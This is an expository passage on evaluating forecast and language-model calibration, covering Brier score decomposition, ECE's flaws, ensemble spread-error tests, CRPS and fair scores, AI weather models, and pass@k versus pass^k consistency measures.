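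*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reports that a proof published in 2009 was wrong. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) gives a valid one by requiring autocalibration. In the yes-or-no case, this means that events given probability *f* happen with frequency *f*. The calibration error is then zero, and the average Brier loss on those events is *f*(1 − *f*), which equals the spread. Autocalibrated forecasters therefore rank the same on sharpness as on Brier score. For example, A and B have spreads of 0.20 and 0.24, which equal their Brier scores. The ideal forecast has the best expected score of all, so it must also be the sharpest of the autocalibrated ones. C is miscalibrated and has a loss of 0.30 despite a spread of zero.

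For other proper scores, the argument requires measuring a forecast's sharpness by its expected score if it were true. Other measures can rank forecasts differently. Suppose one model assigns equal probability to a treaty dating from 1914 or 1939, while another assigns equal probability to every year from 1920 to 1932. The first model's forecast has about eleven times the variance, but it narrows the answer to two years instead of thirteen. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) discusses such conflicts between variance and entropy, which measures uncertainty while ignoring how far apart the possibilities are.

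Pohle generalised the proof to every kind of forecast that has a suitable score, and argued for replacing sharpness with resolution. His main reason is that perfect calibration is rare in practice, and the sharpness principle doesn't cover miscalibrated forecasters. He gives the example of a forecaster who sees μ with random error but treats it as exact. If the error has variance 0.5, this forecaster's mean squared error is 1.5. The climatological forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has a mean squared error of 2, so a rule that rejected every miscalibrated forecaster would keep the one with the larger error. Shrinking the miscalibrated forecaster's predictions by a third would correct the miscalibration and reduce the error to 1.33.

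Resolution also gives credit for information that a forecaster has but misuses. One of Pohle's forecasters knows μ exactly but predicts −μ, which gives it a high mean squared error of 5. Its resolution is still as high as the ideal forecaster's, since reversing the sign would make it ideal. Pohle acknowledges that resolution is harder to measure than sharpness. Sharpness can be calculated from the forecasts alone, while resolution requires an estimate of how outcomes vary with the forecasts.

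Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, questioned the reason for adding sharpness. They argued that the four-forecaster example is unrealistic for data that arrive over time, and that in a more realistic example, existing methods can distinguish the forecasters. These methods include checking whether successive PIT values are independent and comparing forecasts by the information they contain. In an earlier working paper, they had concluded that there is "no need for a subsidiary criterion of sharpness".

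Tsyplakov replied with the example of a series in which each number is computed from the previous one by a complicated rule, plus a little noise. A forecaster who always gives the series' long-run distribution passes ordinary PIT checks, because they don't detect the pattern. Someone who knows the rule can predict the next number far more precisely and gets a better proper score. But Tsyplakov agreed that a separate criterion of sharpness is somewhat excessive, because a proper score already combines sharpness with calibration.

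For testing language models, the disagreement matters less than it may seem. A proper score ranks A above B and C without a separate rule for sharpness, and Murphy's split shows why B and C did worse. "Calibration first" works best as advice on which fault to look for first. As a strict pass mark, it would put B ahead of a version of A that said "85%" instead of "80%", even though that version would have the better Brier score (0.201 against 0.24). None of these writers recommends rewarding sharpness in forecasts whose calibration nobody has checked.

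### Checking a language model

The standard plot of calibration is the reliability diagram, so named because meteorologists call calibration "reliability". The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

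Each bin needs more questions than people tend to expect. If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent questions, the observed share will usually fall within $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of *p*. For a true rate of 70%, this margin is 13 percentage points with 50 questions and 5 points with about 340. A benchmark of 500 questions spread over ten bins can therefore detect only large calibration errors. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 questions will get exactly 40 right about 14% of the time. Rerunning the same questions doesn't solve this, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

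The evaluator should then repeat the check within subgroups, such as subjects, languages or question lengths. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every medical and legal answer may be right 90% of the time in medicine and 50% of the time in law. With equal numbers of each, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, but a lawyer who relies on its stated confidence will trust its answers too much. The model could also improve its resolution by taking the subject into account.

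Strict tests on many subgroups will fail good forecasters, however. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated one forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and another who knew only part of what determined it. Each forecaster's probabilities were sorted into five bins, giving 25 combinations. The fully informed forecaster passed only if the frequency of events fell inside that forecaster's stated bin in every combination that occurred. This happened only 11% of the time with 10,000 forecasts, because some combinations were very rare, and 85% of the time with a million. It is better to choose a few important subgroups before seeing the results, and to look at the size of the gap between forecast and observed frequency in each, along with its margin of error.

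Some calibration faults can be found without knowing the right answers. If exactly one of four options is correct, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They presented each option in turn as the model's own answer and asked how confident the model was in it. Depending on how they asked, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, so the average confidence per option was between 50% and 79% when it should have been 25%.

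The totals were lower, at 135% to 243%, when the researchers presented the same options as the user's answers. The models were more confident in an answer just because it appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the method. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking how confident it is, which improved calibration without retraining.

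The experiment covers options the models would not have chosen, so the totals don't directly measure overconfidence in ordinary answers. But they show that evaluators can't take a single stated percentage at face value. A model whose percentages add up to 100% can still be badly calibrated, for instance if it always gives 100% to one option and 0% to the rest, even when that option is wrong.

### What expected calibration error leaves out

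AI researchers often reduce the reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. One of the smaller models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, went from 68% to 73% correct in its usual chat format, but its calibration worsened, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.04 to 0.24. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement. The Brier score, calculated from the probabilities of all four options, worsened from 0.17 to 0.25, which confirms that the model's probabilities had become less useful.

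That confirmation is needed because ECE is not a proper score. Models A and B in the table both have an ECE of zero, so a model that can tell the claims apart does no worse on ECE by reporting 60% for all of them. With a limited number of questions, it can even get a lower ECE that way. Suppose a model can correctly estimate that each claim in one group of 50 has an 80% chance of being true and each in another group of 50 has a 40% chance. If it reports these probabilities, chance alone will give it an average ECE of about 0.050. If it reports 60% every time, all 100 claims fall into one bin, chance errors partly cancel, and the average falls to about 0.036. Rewarding a low ECE would therefore train the model to withhold information about which claims are more likely to be true.

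*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that the problem goes beyond ECE by proving that no measure in a broad class of calibration measures can always make honest reporting the best strategy. It also presents a measure that comes close when small random disturbances affect the probabilities of events.

ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose a model says "72%" on 50 questions and gets 30 right, and "78%" on another 50 and gets 45 right. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the model is off by 12 points in each, and the ECE is 0.12. Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem by making chance errors look like miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 questions, with its confidence spread evenly from 0% to 100%, will have an ECE of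 about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. Pohle avoids bins by fitting a smooth curve to the outcomes, but the evaluator must still choose how much to smooth.

An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the binning method, the number of questions and the value a calibrated model would get by chance. It can help locate a problem, but a proper score is safer for ranking or training models.

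### Why judging only the disasters rewards alarmists

A reviewer can validly group cases by forecast but not by outcome. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each day. An honest forecaster says "1%" every day, and an alarmist says "90%". If the reviewer looks only at the days with accidents, the honest forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.98 and the alarmist's is 0.01. Over all days, the honest forecaster's loss is 0.01 and the alarmist's is 0.80.

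*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, one forecaster made the best possible predictions, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. High outcomes are partly due to chance that nobody could have foreseen, so a forecaster who always aims too high will be closer when they occur.

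The researchers list cases in which the public judged forecasters this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. Six scientists and an official had not warned the public of it, and in 2012 a court convicted them of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

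Reviews of AI models can have the same flaw. A developer who checks a model's confidence only on its wrong answers will prefer a model that is unsure of everything, while one who checks it only on right answers will prefer a model that is always certain. Either review can help find particular faults, but neither can show which model's confidence is more accurate.

To study rare or dangerous cases fairly, an evaluator can select them by something known before the outcome, such as the question's topic or the forecast itself. For example, they could take every case where a model put the risk above 20% and count how often the harm occurred, then do the same for cases below 20% to catch missed warnings. For forecasts of quantities, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted proper scores, which give extreme values more weight but still count cases where nothing extreme happened.

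## Comparing spread with error, as weather forecasters do

An evaluator can check a stated probability by counting outcomes. When a model instead gives different answers on different runs, the evaluator needs to know how much the answers should differ. Weather services handle the same problem with ensembles by comparing an ensemble's spread with the size of its errors.

### What an ensemble's spread predicts

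Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting state can grow enough within days to change a forecast from dry to stormy. The forecasts in a weather ensemble therefore start from slightly different conditions. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) explains that ECMWF also adds random disturbances during each run to represent flaws in the forecasting model itself.

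If an ensemble's members are equally plausible forecasts of tomorrow's weather, the real weather should behave like one more member. The average of their temperatures should usually be close to the real temperature when they are within a degree of each other, and large errors should be common when they are ten degrees apart. The spread therefore predicts the ensemble's error, and forecasters can check that prediction when the weather arrives.

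### The spread-error test

Suppose the *M* members and the true value *y* are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The members' average, $\bar x$, misses μ by a chance amount with variance σ²/*M*, and the truth differs from μ with variance σ². These deviations are independent, so their variances add up:

$$E\big[(\bar x-y)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2.$$

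The forecaster doesn't know σ² but can estimate it from the members as $s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$. Over many cases, the mean squared error of the ensemble average should therefore be (*M* + 1)/*M* times the average of $s^2$, even if σ² changes from case to case. Some software divides by *M* instead of *M* − 1 when computing the variance, which changes the factor to (*M* + 1)/(*M* − 1). *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) uses this form.

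Suppose a model answers several hundred numerical questions ten times each, and the variance of its ten answers averages 4. If that spread accurately reflected the model's uncertainty, the mean squared error of its averaged answers would be 4.4. If the observed error is 16, the model's spread, measured as a standard deviation, is about half what it should be, because √(4.4/16) is 0.52.

Before calling the model overconfident, the evaluator should check whether its answers err in a consistent direction. A model with the right spread whose answers average 3.4 units too high would also have a mean squared error of about 16 (4.4 + 3.4²). Its answers need to be lowered by 3.4 units, not spread more widely. Mistakes in the answer key also increase the measured error. Dirkson and Buehner subtract the variance of the observation errors before comparing spread with error.

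A common shortcut is to compare the root-mean-square error with the average of the ensembles' standard deviations. Fortin and colleagues warned against this in *Why should ensemble spread match the RMSE of the ensemble mean?* (2014). If the standard deviation is 1 on half the questions and 3 on the other half, the average is 2, but the square root of the average variance is √5, or 2.24. A large, perfect ensemble would have a root-mean-square error of 2.24, so the shortcut would make its spread look 11% too small. This penalizes models for being more certain on some questions than on others, although evaluators want to see that variation. Averaging the variances before taking the square root avoids the problem.

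### Rank histograms

A rank histogram shows where the truth falls within the ensemble. For each case, the forecaster counts how many members lie below the true value. With ten members, the count can be anything from zero to ten, and all eleven values are equally likely if the truth behaves like another member. The histogram over many cases is then flat, like the even spread of PIT values in the previous section.

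A U shape means the truth falls at the edges of the ensemble too often, usually because the spread is too small. A dome means the truth falls in the middle too often, so the spread is too large. A slope indicates bias. For example, if most true values rank near the top, the members are too low.

Rank histograms suit language models because they don't depend on units. In a set of questions about dates and populations, an error of three million people would far outweigh an error of three years in the mean squared error, but in a rank histogram every question counts equally. But language models often repeat the same number, so the evaluator has to break ties at random when the true value equals several of the model's answers.

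*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) explains that these shapes can mislead. A flat histogram can come from faults that cancel, as with the three students of Hamill's forecaster. A U shape can come from an ensemble that is too high in some situations and too low in others. If a model dates ancient events too late and modern ones too early, widening the spread of its answers would hide these errors without correcting them. Tests of whether a histogram is flat also require independent cases, so fifty questions about the same article don't count as fifty independent cases.

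### Why one bad miss proves little

Ensembles with the largest spread have the largest errors on average, but in individual cases an ensemble with less spread often has the larger error. Suppose two calibrated forecasts have normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrower one has the larger error about one time in five.

The correlation between spread and error is therefore low even for perfect ensembles, as Whitaker and Loughe pointed out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* (1998). *Forecasting mesoscale uncertainty*, by Grimit and Mass, gives √(2/π), or about 0.80, as the upper limit for the correlation between the standard deviation and the absolute error. The correlation would be zero if the right spread were the same every day, and it approaches the upper limit only if the spread varies enormously from day to day. With the variation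 typical of real ensembles, a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of only about 0.36 to 0.53 under the same theory.

An evaluator can find the limit on the correlation between spread and error for a particular set of forecasts by treating one randomly chosen ensemble member as the truth. Hopson, Weiss and Webster did this with ECMWF rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*. At the four forecast ranges they tested, the actual correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, while a perfect ensemble would have had correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. At the longer ranges, a correlation of 0.4 was most of what these forecasts could have achieved, though it is well below 1.0.

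A more informative method is to group cases by spread and compare each group's average squared error with its average variance. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner did this in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* for forecasts of near-surface pressure patterns two to six weeks ahead. At a location in northern Europe, individual cases were widely scattered, but the averages of ten groups lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.62. A slope of 1 would mean that differences in spread fully matched differences in expected error. In parts of eastern Canada, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a narrow ensemble there gave no reason for extra confidence.

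Part of the shortfall from 1 arises because the ensembles have few members. A variance estimated from ten normally distributed answers has a standard error of 47% of the true value, so some of the narrowest ensembles are narrow only by chance. One wrong answer from a widely spread ensemble, or even one large miss from a narrow one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the spread is right.

*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) separates two questions that the correlation between spread and error combines: whether the spread varies enough to be useful, and whether it varies with the expected error. For the forecasts it examined, statistical correction could make the spread match the error as well as a perfect ensemble's would, but this removed some of the information in the spread's variation. An AI model whose answers are equally spread on every question could likewise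 pass the spread-error test without showing users which answers to doubt.

### How a bad ensemble can pass both tests

Weather centres often tune their ensembles until spread matches error. Dirkson and Buehner argue that this can make forecasts worse. In one of their simulations, 50 ensemble members each predict how far a quantity, such as temperature, will be from normal. Each member's predictions have a variance of 4 across all cases, while the true values have a variance of 1, so the predictions are typically twice as far from normal as the true values.

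This ensemble nevertheless passes the spread-error test, with an average variance of 0.70 and a mean squared error of 0.71, and its rank histogram is flat. But when the ensemble predicts something unusual, the truth tends to fall among the members closest to normal, and the forecasts greatly exaggerate the chance of extremes. Shrinking the ensemble average towards normal by 46% would cut its mean squared error to about 0.02.

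The test misses this because several faults can cancel. Dirkson and Buehner show that the expected gap between spread and error is

$$\frac{M+1}{M}\,E[s^2] - E\big[(\bar x-y)^2\big] = -(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta\Sigma.$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the long-run averages of the members and the truth, and Δσ² is the difference between their long-run variances. ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. A calibrated ensemble has zero for all three, but the test only requires the whole expression to be zero. In the simulation, the expression is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.

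The test can also lead an evaluator to the wrong repair. In another example, the members are again twice as far from normal as the truth, with an average variance of 0.4 and a mean squared error of 1.0. Halving every member's distance from normal makes spread and error match at 0.1. Adding random noise to each member also makes them match, but at 1.0, which leaves ten times the error. An evaluator who looks only at the gap between spread and error can't tell which repair is better, and may add noise because the original spread was smaller than the error.

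As a remedy, they propose reporting three statistics separately: the bias in the average, the bias in the long-run variance, and the difference between two correlations. The first correlation is between pairs of ensemble members, and the second is between members and the truth. If the first is higher, the ensemble overstates how predictable the outcome is.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. In five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member operational ensemble, Dirkson and Buehner found a region of the southeastern United States where spread matched error once they had removed the average bias, yet the forecasts varied too much from day to day. That example covers one summer, and their results for rank histograms assume normal distributions. The tests are still useful because a calibrated ensemble must pass them, so a clear failure shows that something is wrong. But it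 doesn't show what to change, and an ensemble can pass without being calibrated.

### A score that credits justified spread

The spread-error test rates a whole collection of forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can rate each one, and it is proper. For a forecast distribution and a true value *y*, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E|X-X'|,$$

where *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The distance term, $E|X-y|$, measures how far the forecast is from the truth on average. The spread term, $\tfrac12 E|X-X'|$, is subtracted, which gives a wide forecast credit for its spread.

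Suppose a bus is on time on 70% of days and ten minutes late on the rest, and nobody can tell which days are which. A draw from an honest forecast differs from the truth 42% of the time, always by ten minutes, so the distance term averages 4.2. Two draws from the forecast differ just as often, so the spread term, which is half their average distance, is 2.1. Subtracting it gives an expected score of 2.1. A forecaster who always says "on time" has an average distance term of 3.0 and no spread, so their expected score is 3.0, which is worse. Without the spread term, the honest forecast would score 4.2, worse than the forecaster who always says "on time".

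These figures are ten times the losses for "70% A" and "100% A" under the Brier score and the absolute difference. The CRPS is the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most *t*?", summed over every threshold *t*. Without the spread term, the CRPS becomes the improper score that rewards exaggeration.

The same holds for any distribution of outcomes. The median is the single value with the smallest expected distance from the truth, so a forecaster judged only on distance does best by putting every draw there. If the forecast has cumulative distribution *F* and the truth follows *G*, the expected full score exceeds the best possible one by $\int (F(t)-G(t))^2\,dt$, which is zero only when the two distributions match. Unjustified spread doesn't improve the score either. A forecaster who gives the bus a 50% chance of being late gets a larger spread credit of 2.5, but the distance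 term rises to 5.0, for a score of 2.5.

### Fair scores for small ensembles

With *M* draws, the usual estimate of the spread term averages the distance over all *M*² pairs. In *M* of those pairs, a draw is paired with itself and the distance is zero, so the estimate is too low by a factor of (*M* − 1)/*M*. With two draws, this halves the credit for spread.

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* calculates how strongly this favours overconfidence. If the truth has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ensembles score best on average when their members are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. Dividing by *M*(*M* − 1) instead of *M*² corrects this, making a standard deviation of 1 the best choice for any ensemble of two or more members. Ferro calls a score fair if an ensemble does best, on average, when its members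 come from the same distribution as the truth.

The Brier score has the same problem when an evaluator uses the share of runs that give an answer as its probability. If an event has a 25% chance, a model sampled twice does best never to predict it, and a model sampled four times does best to predict it on 17% of runs. When *i* of *M* runs predict the event, the fair version subtracts

$$\frac{i\,(M-i)}{M^2(M-1)}$$

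from the usual loss. With a single run, no fair score can distinguish a good ensemble from a bad one. The ordinary Brier score then gives an expected loss of 0.25 to a model that always answers "no" and 0.375 to one that answers "yes" on an honest 25% of runs.

Oddly, fair scores don't penalize a single stray member if all the others are exactly right. With nine correct runs out of ten, the usual Brier loss is 0.01, and the correction cancels it. The formulas also assume that the members are independent. Ten separate runs of a language model on the same question are independent, but ten guesses listed in one response are not, because the earlier guesses influence the later ones. The correction matters most for small ensembles. For two real seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro reports that the correction lowered the scores by about 5% and usually left the ranking unchanged.

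### What AI weather models learned from their losses

AI weather models offer a test of how training scores affect spread. The early ones learned from decades of past weather by minimising squared error. Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A realistic forecast puts all the rain in one town. It is exactly right half the time and wrong about both towns otherwise, so its squared error, summed over the two towns, averages 400. A forecast of 10 mm in both towns always has a squared error of 200. Training on squared error therefore favours the 10 mm forecast, even though neither town will get 10 mm.

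As a result, the models' maps became blurry, especially at longer ranges. The spread-error formula shows why blurring improved their scores. A single realistic forecast (*M* = 1) has an expected squared error of 2σ², while the average of all possible outcomes has σ², so the single forecast's root-mean-square error is √2 times as large. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that a single-forecast model can get below this error at long range only by removing variability, which makes it underestimate the chance of unusual weather.

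Researchers tested Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather by combining nine forecasts from each model, started at different times, into an ensemble. GraphCast had smaller errors on single forecasts, but the two tied on CRPS, which scores the whole ensemble. The researchers also trained versions of their own model to minimise squared error over periods ranging from 6 hours to nearly three days. As the period lengthened, single-forecast error fell substantially, but CRPS improved much less because the spread shrank. A developer who looked only at single-forecast error would have kept the versions with too little spread.

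Starting such models from varied conditions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) made an ensemble from GraphCast this way and added disturbances to increase its spread. The ensemble remained overconfident, with too little spread for its error and U-shaped rank histograms.

Their own model, GenCast, generates one possible future at a time. It starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a weather map for 12 hours ahead, guided by the two previous maps. Repeating this 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise produces another member of the ensemble. In tests on 2019 weather, 50-member GenCast ensembles had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. The GenCast ensembles' spread usually matched their error, and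 their rank histograms tended to be flat. GenCast's training also uses squared errors, but it applies them to removing noise from individual maps, so the model can produce distinct futures instead of their average.

AIFS-CRPS is a cleaner test of the loss, because ECMWF already had a similar model, AIFS, trained on squared error. Lang and colleagues kept most of the design, added random noise as an input and replaced the loss with a version of the CRPS. In training, the model produces two or four forecasts from the same starting state, and the loss compares them with the weather that followed. The researchers gave the fair CRPS a weight of 95% and the ordinary CRPS 5%, because with the fair CRPS alone, one forecast could take any value without penalty when the others were exactly right.

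The squared-error model lost fine detail over a ten-day forecast, while members of the new AIFS-CRPS ensemble showed no visible blurring. AIFS-CRPS also outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast ranges up to about two weeks. Its training examples contained only the weather that occurred, not how uncertain the forecast should have been each day, but training on the score was enough to produce a useful spread.

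*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced FGN, a successor to GenCast that, like AIFS-CRPS, turns random inputs directly into different forecasts. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that extra forecasts therefore take little computation, because the model doesn't need many refinement steps. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), the advantage over physics-based models extends to record-breaking heat.

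Evidence also suggests that a good ensemble doesn't require probabilistic training. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made ensembles from existing single-forecast models by randomly altering their internal parameters. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, which grew out of AIFS-CRPS, was best at every forecast range, but at ten days the altered AIFS trailed it by only 0.036 on a CRPS-based scale where 0 is the skill of long-run weather statistics and 1 is perfect. The altered models were weaker mainly at getting their spread right and keeping different variables consistent with one another.

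*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) warns that models can do well on both CRPS and the spread-to-error ratio and still be miscalibrated. The CRPS also scores only one quantity at a time. A forecast can give each of two towns the right chance of rain and still be wrong about how often it rains in both at once.

### Where the comparison with language models is weak

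Many questions put to language models have categorical answers, such as "Paris" or "Lyon", which have no average or variance. An evaluator can instead measure spread by the share of runs that give the most common answer, or by the entropy of the answers. Grimit and Mass compared such measures by simulating perfect 50-member ensembles, sorting the values into ten categories and predicting whether each forecast would land in the right one. Basing the prediction on past cases with a similar share of members in the most common category improved the Brier score by 10% over always stating the average success rate. Entropy gave nearly the same improvement, while variance gave only 2.5%. Using each category's share of members directly as its probability gave 16%, so evaluators should avoid reducing repeated answers to a single measure of spread where possible.

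A language model's spread also depends on temperature. Raising the temperature makes answers differ more without giving the model new information about which answers are doubtful. An evaluator could choose the temperature at which spread matches error on average, but that may just add noise, as in the second example from Dirkson and Buehner. A spread-error result therefore applies only to the model at the settings tested. The evaluator should also check that spread is larger on questions where errors are larger.

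A weather ensemble starts from varied versions of the evidence, whereas repeated runs of a language model start from the same prompt and parameters. If the model has learned a false date, every run may repeat it. Runs with identical starting points can still produce a useful spread. The weather model AIFS-CRPS learned to produce one from random noise alone, but its training compared its forecasts with real weather. A language model's initial training uses a proper score, the logarithmic score, but rewards predicting what people wrote, which may differ from what is true. Later training that rewards answers according to whether they are right or wrong then favours repeating the most likely answer.

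The test also needs a true value for each case, and many questions put to language models never get one. If a judge's opinion is used instead, the judge's mistakes count as the model's errors and can make a justified spread look too small. The spread-error test is most reliable for numerical questions with well-documented answers and for forecasts of events whose outcomes will become known.

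## Grading repeated answers to the same question

An evaluator who asks a model the same question several times can summarise the results in two very different ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are. If each run is independently right with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A model that is right on 90% of runs has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once in four runs (pass@4) and a 66% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the right answer afterwards, for example by running a program's tests, while pass^k suits tasks where people act on whichever answer they get.

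The gap between the two measures distinguishes missing knowledge from inconsistency. If a model always gets the same 90 questions out of 100 right and the other ten wrong, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. A second model that gets every question right on 90% of its runs has the same accuracy, but its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 66%.

Evaluators usually run each question more than *k* times to get a steadier estimate. If *c* of *n* runs are right, they estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only right answers, which is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With nine right answers in ten runs, pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%. Raising 9/10 to the fourth power instead gives 66%. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because lucky results raise a fourth power by more than unlucky ones lower it.

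### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues presented in November 2026, applies both measures to tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Others involve simple sums, formatting instructions or rearranging symbols by a rule. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model does well on a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and the variations.

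The researchers used social media posts about new models' elementary mistakes to decide which skills to test, then wrote new questions. Each seed question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and startling for a leading model to get wrong. It also had to be one that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each answered it four times in May or June 2026.

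Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The best five answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single runs. All five scored 100% on the family version of pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that no Google model came first, although the exam was Google's.

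Independent errors alone would explain most of the fall from about 97% to 86%, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also has only 136 families, so a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way, and models a few points apart may be equally good.

The choice of seed questions affects the scores more. A question that all five models get right 99% of the time has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in their 20 attempts, while one they get right 80% of the time has a 99% chance. The exam therefore contains a much larger share of troublesome questions than a random set of easy ones would, so 85.8% isn't an estimate of how consistently the best models handle easy questions in general. Four of the five screening models came from Google and Anthropic, which may also have made the exam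 slightly harder for those companies' later models.

Graders are right to penalise variation on questions like these, where the prompt settles the answer. People usually ask once and see a single answer, so they can't tell whether the model happened to get it right that time. Small error rates also add up in automated work. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step process without an error only 54% of the time.

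### Chatbots that change their answers from day to day

The same case for consistency applies to many questions about public life. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff checked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. One of their five criteria was consistency, which meant giving "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways.

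Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions accurately throughout, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. It also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other faults were more about content than consistency. Chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

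Consistency can't be the only criterion, because a chatbot can consistently give the same outdated figure for ten weeks. A chatbot that changes its answer on the day a policy changes is doing what users need, so an evaluator running a daily test needs a correct answer for each date. A chatbot can also become more consistent by dropping a caveat such as "in Scotland the rules differ", which makes its answer worse.

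Elena Simperl, director of research at the Open Data Institute, wants developers of chatbots that answer questions about public services to address the chatbots' "high levels of inconsistency" and to be open about uncertainty. These demands are compatible if the grader checks for consistency and openness about uncertainty in different parts of the answer.

### When the evidence leaves two answers open

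Pass^k gives misleading scores on questions that the available evidence doesn't settle. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 70% probability to A and 30% to B. If it samples its answer from those probabilities on each run, it is right 58% of the time, and it gets four runs in a row right about 17% of the time (0.7 × 0.7⁴ + 0.3 × 0.3⁴). If it always answers A, both figures are 70%. The table compares three ways of answering, and its last column scores the model's stated confidence in its answer.

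| Behaviour | Right on one run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A, states 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always answers A, states 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Answers A on 70% of runs, stating 70%, and B on the rest, stating 30% | 58% | 92% | 17% | 0.21 |

Pass^4 rightly favours a model that always answers A over one that sometimes answers B, because someone who needs a single answer should get the likelier one. But it gives the same mark to a model that states 70% confidence and a model that claims certainty. The Brier score separates those two, but it doesn't separate the model that always answers A from the one that sometimes answers B. An evaluator needs both measurements to identify the best model, which always answers A and states 70% confidence.

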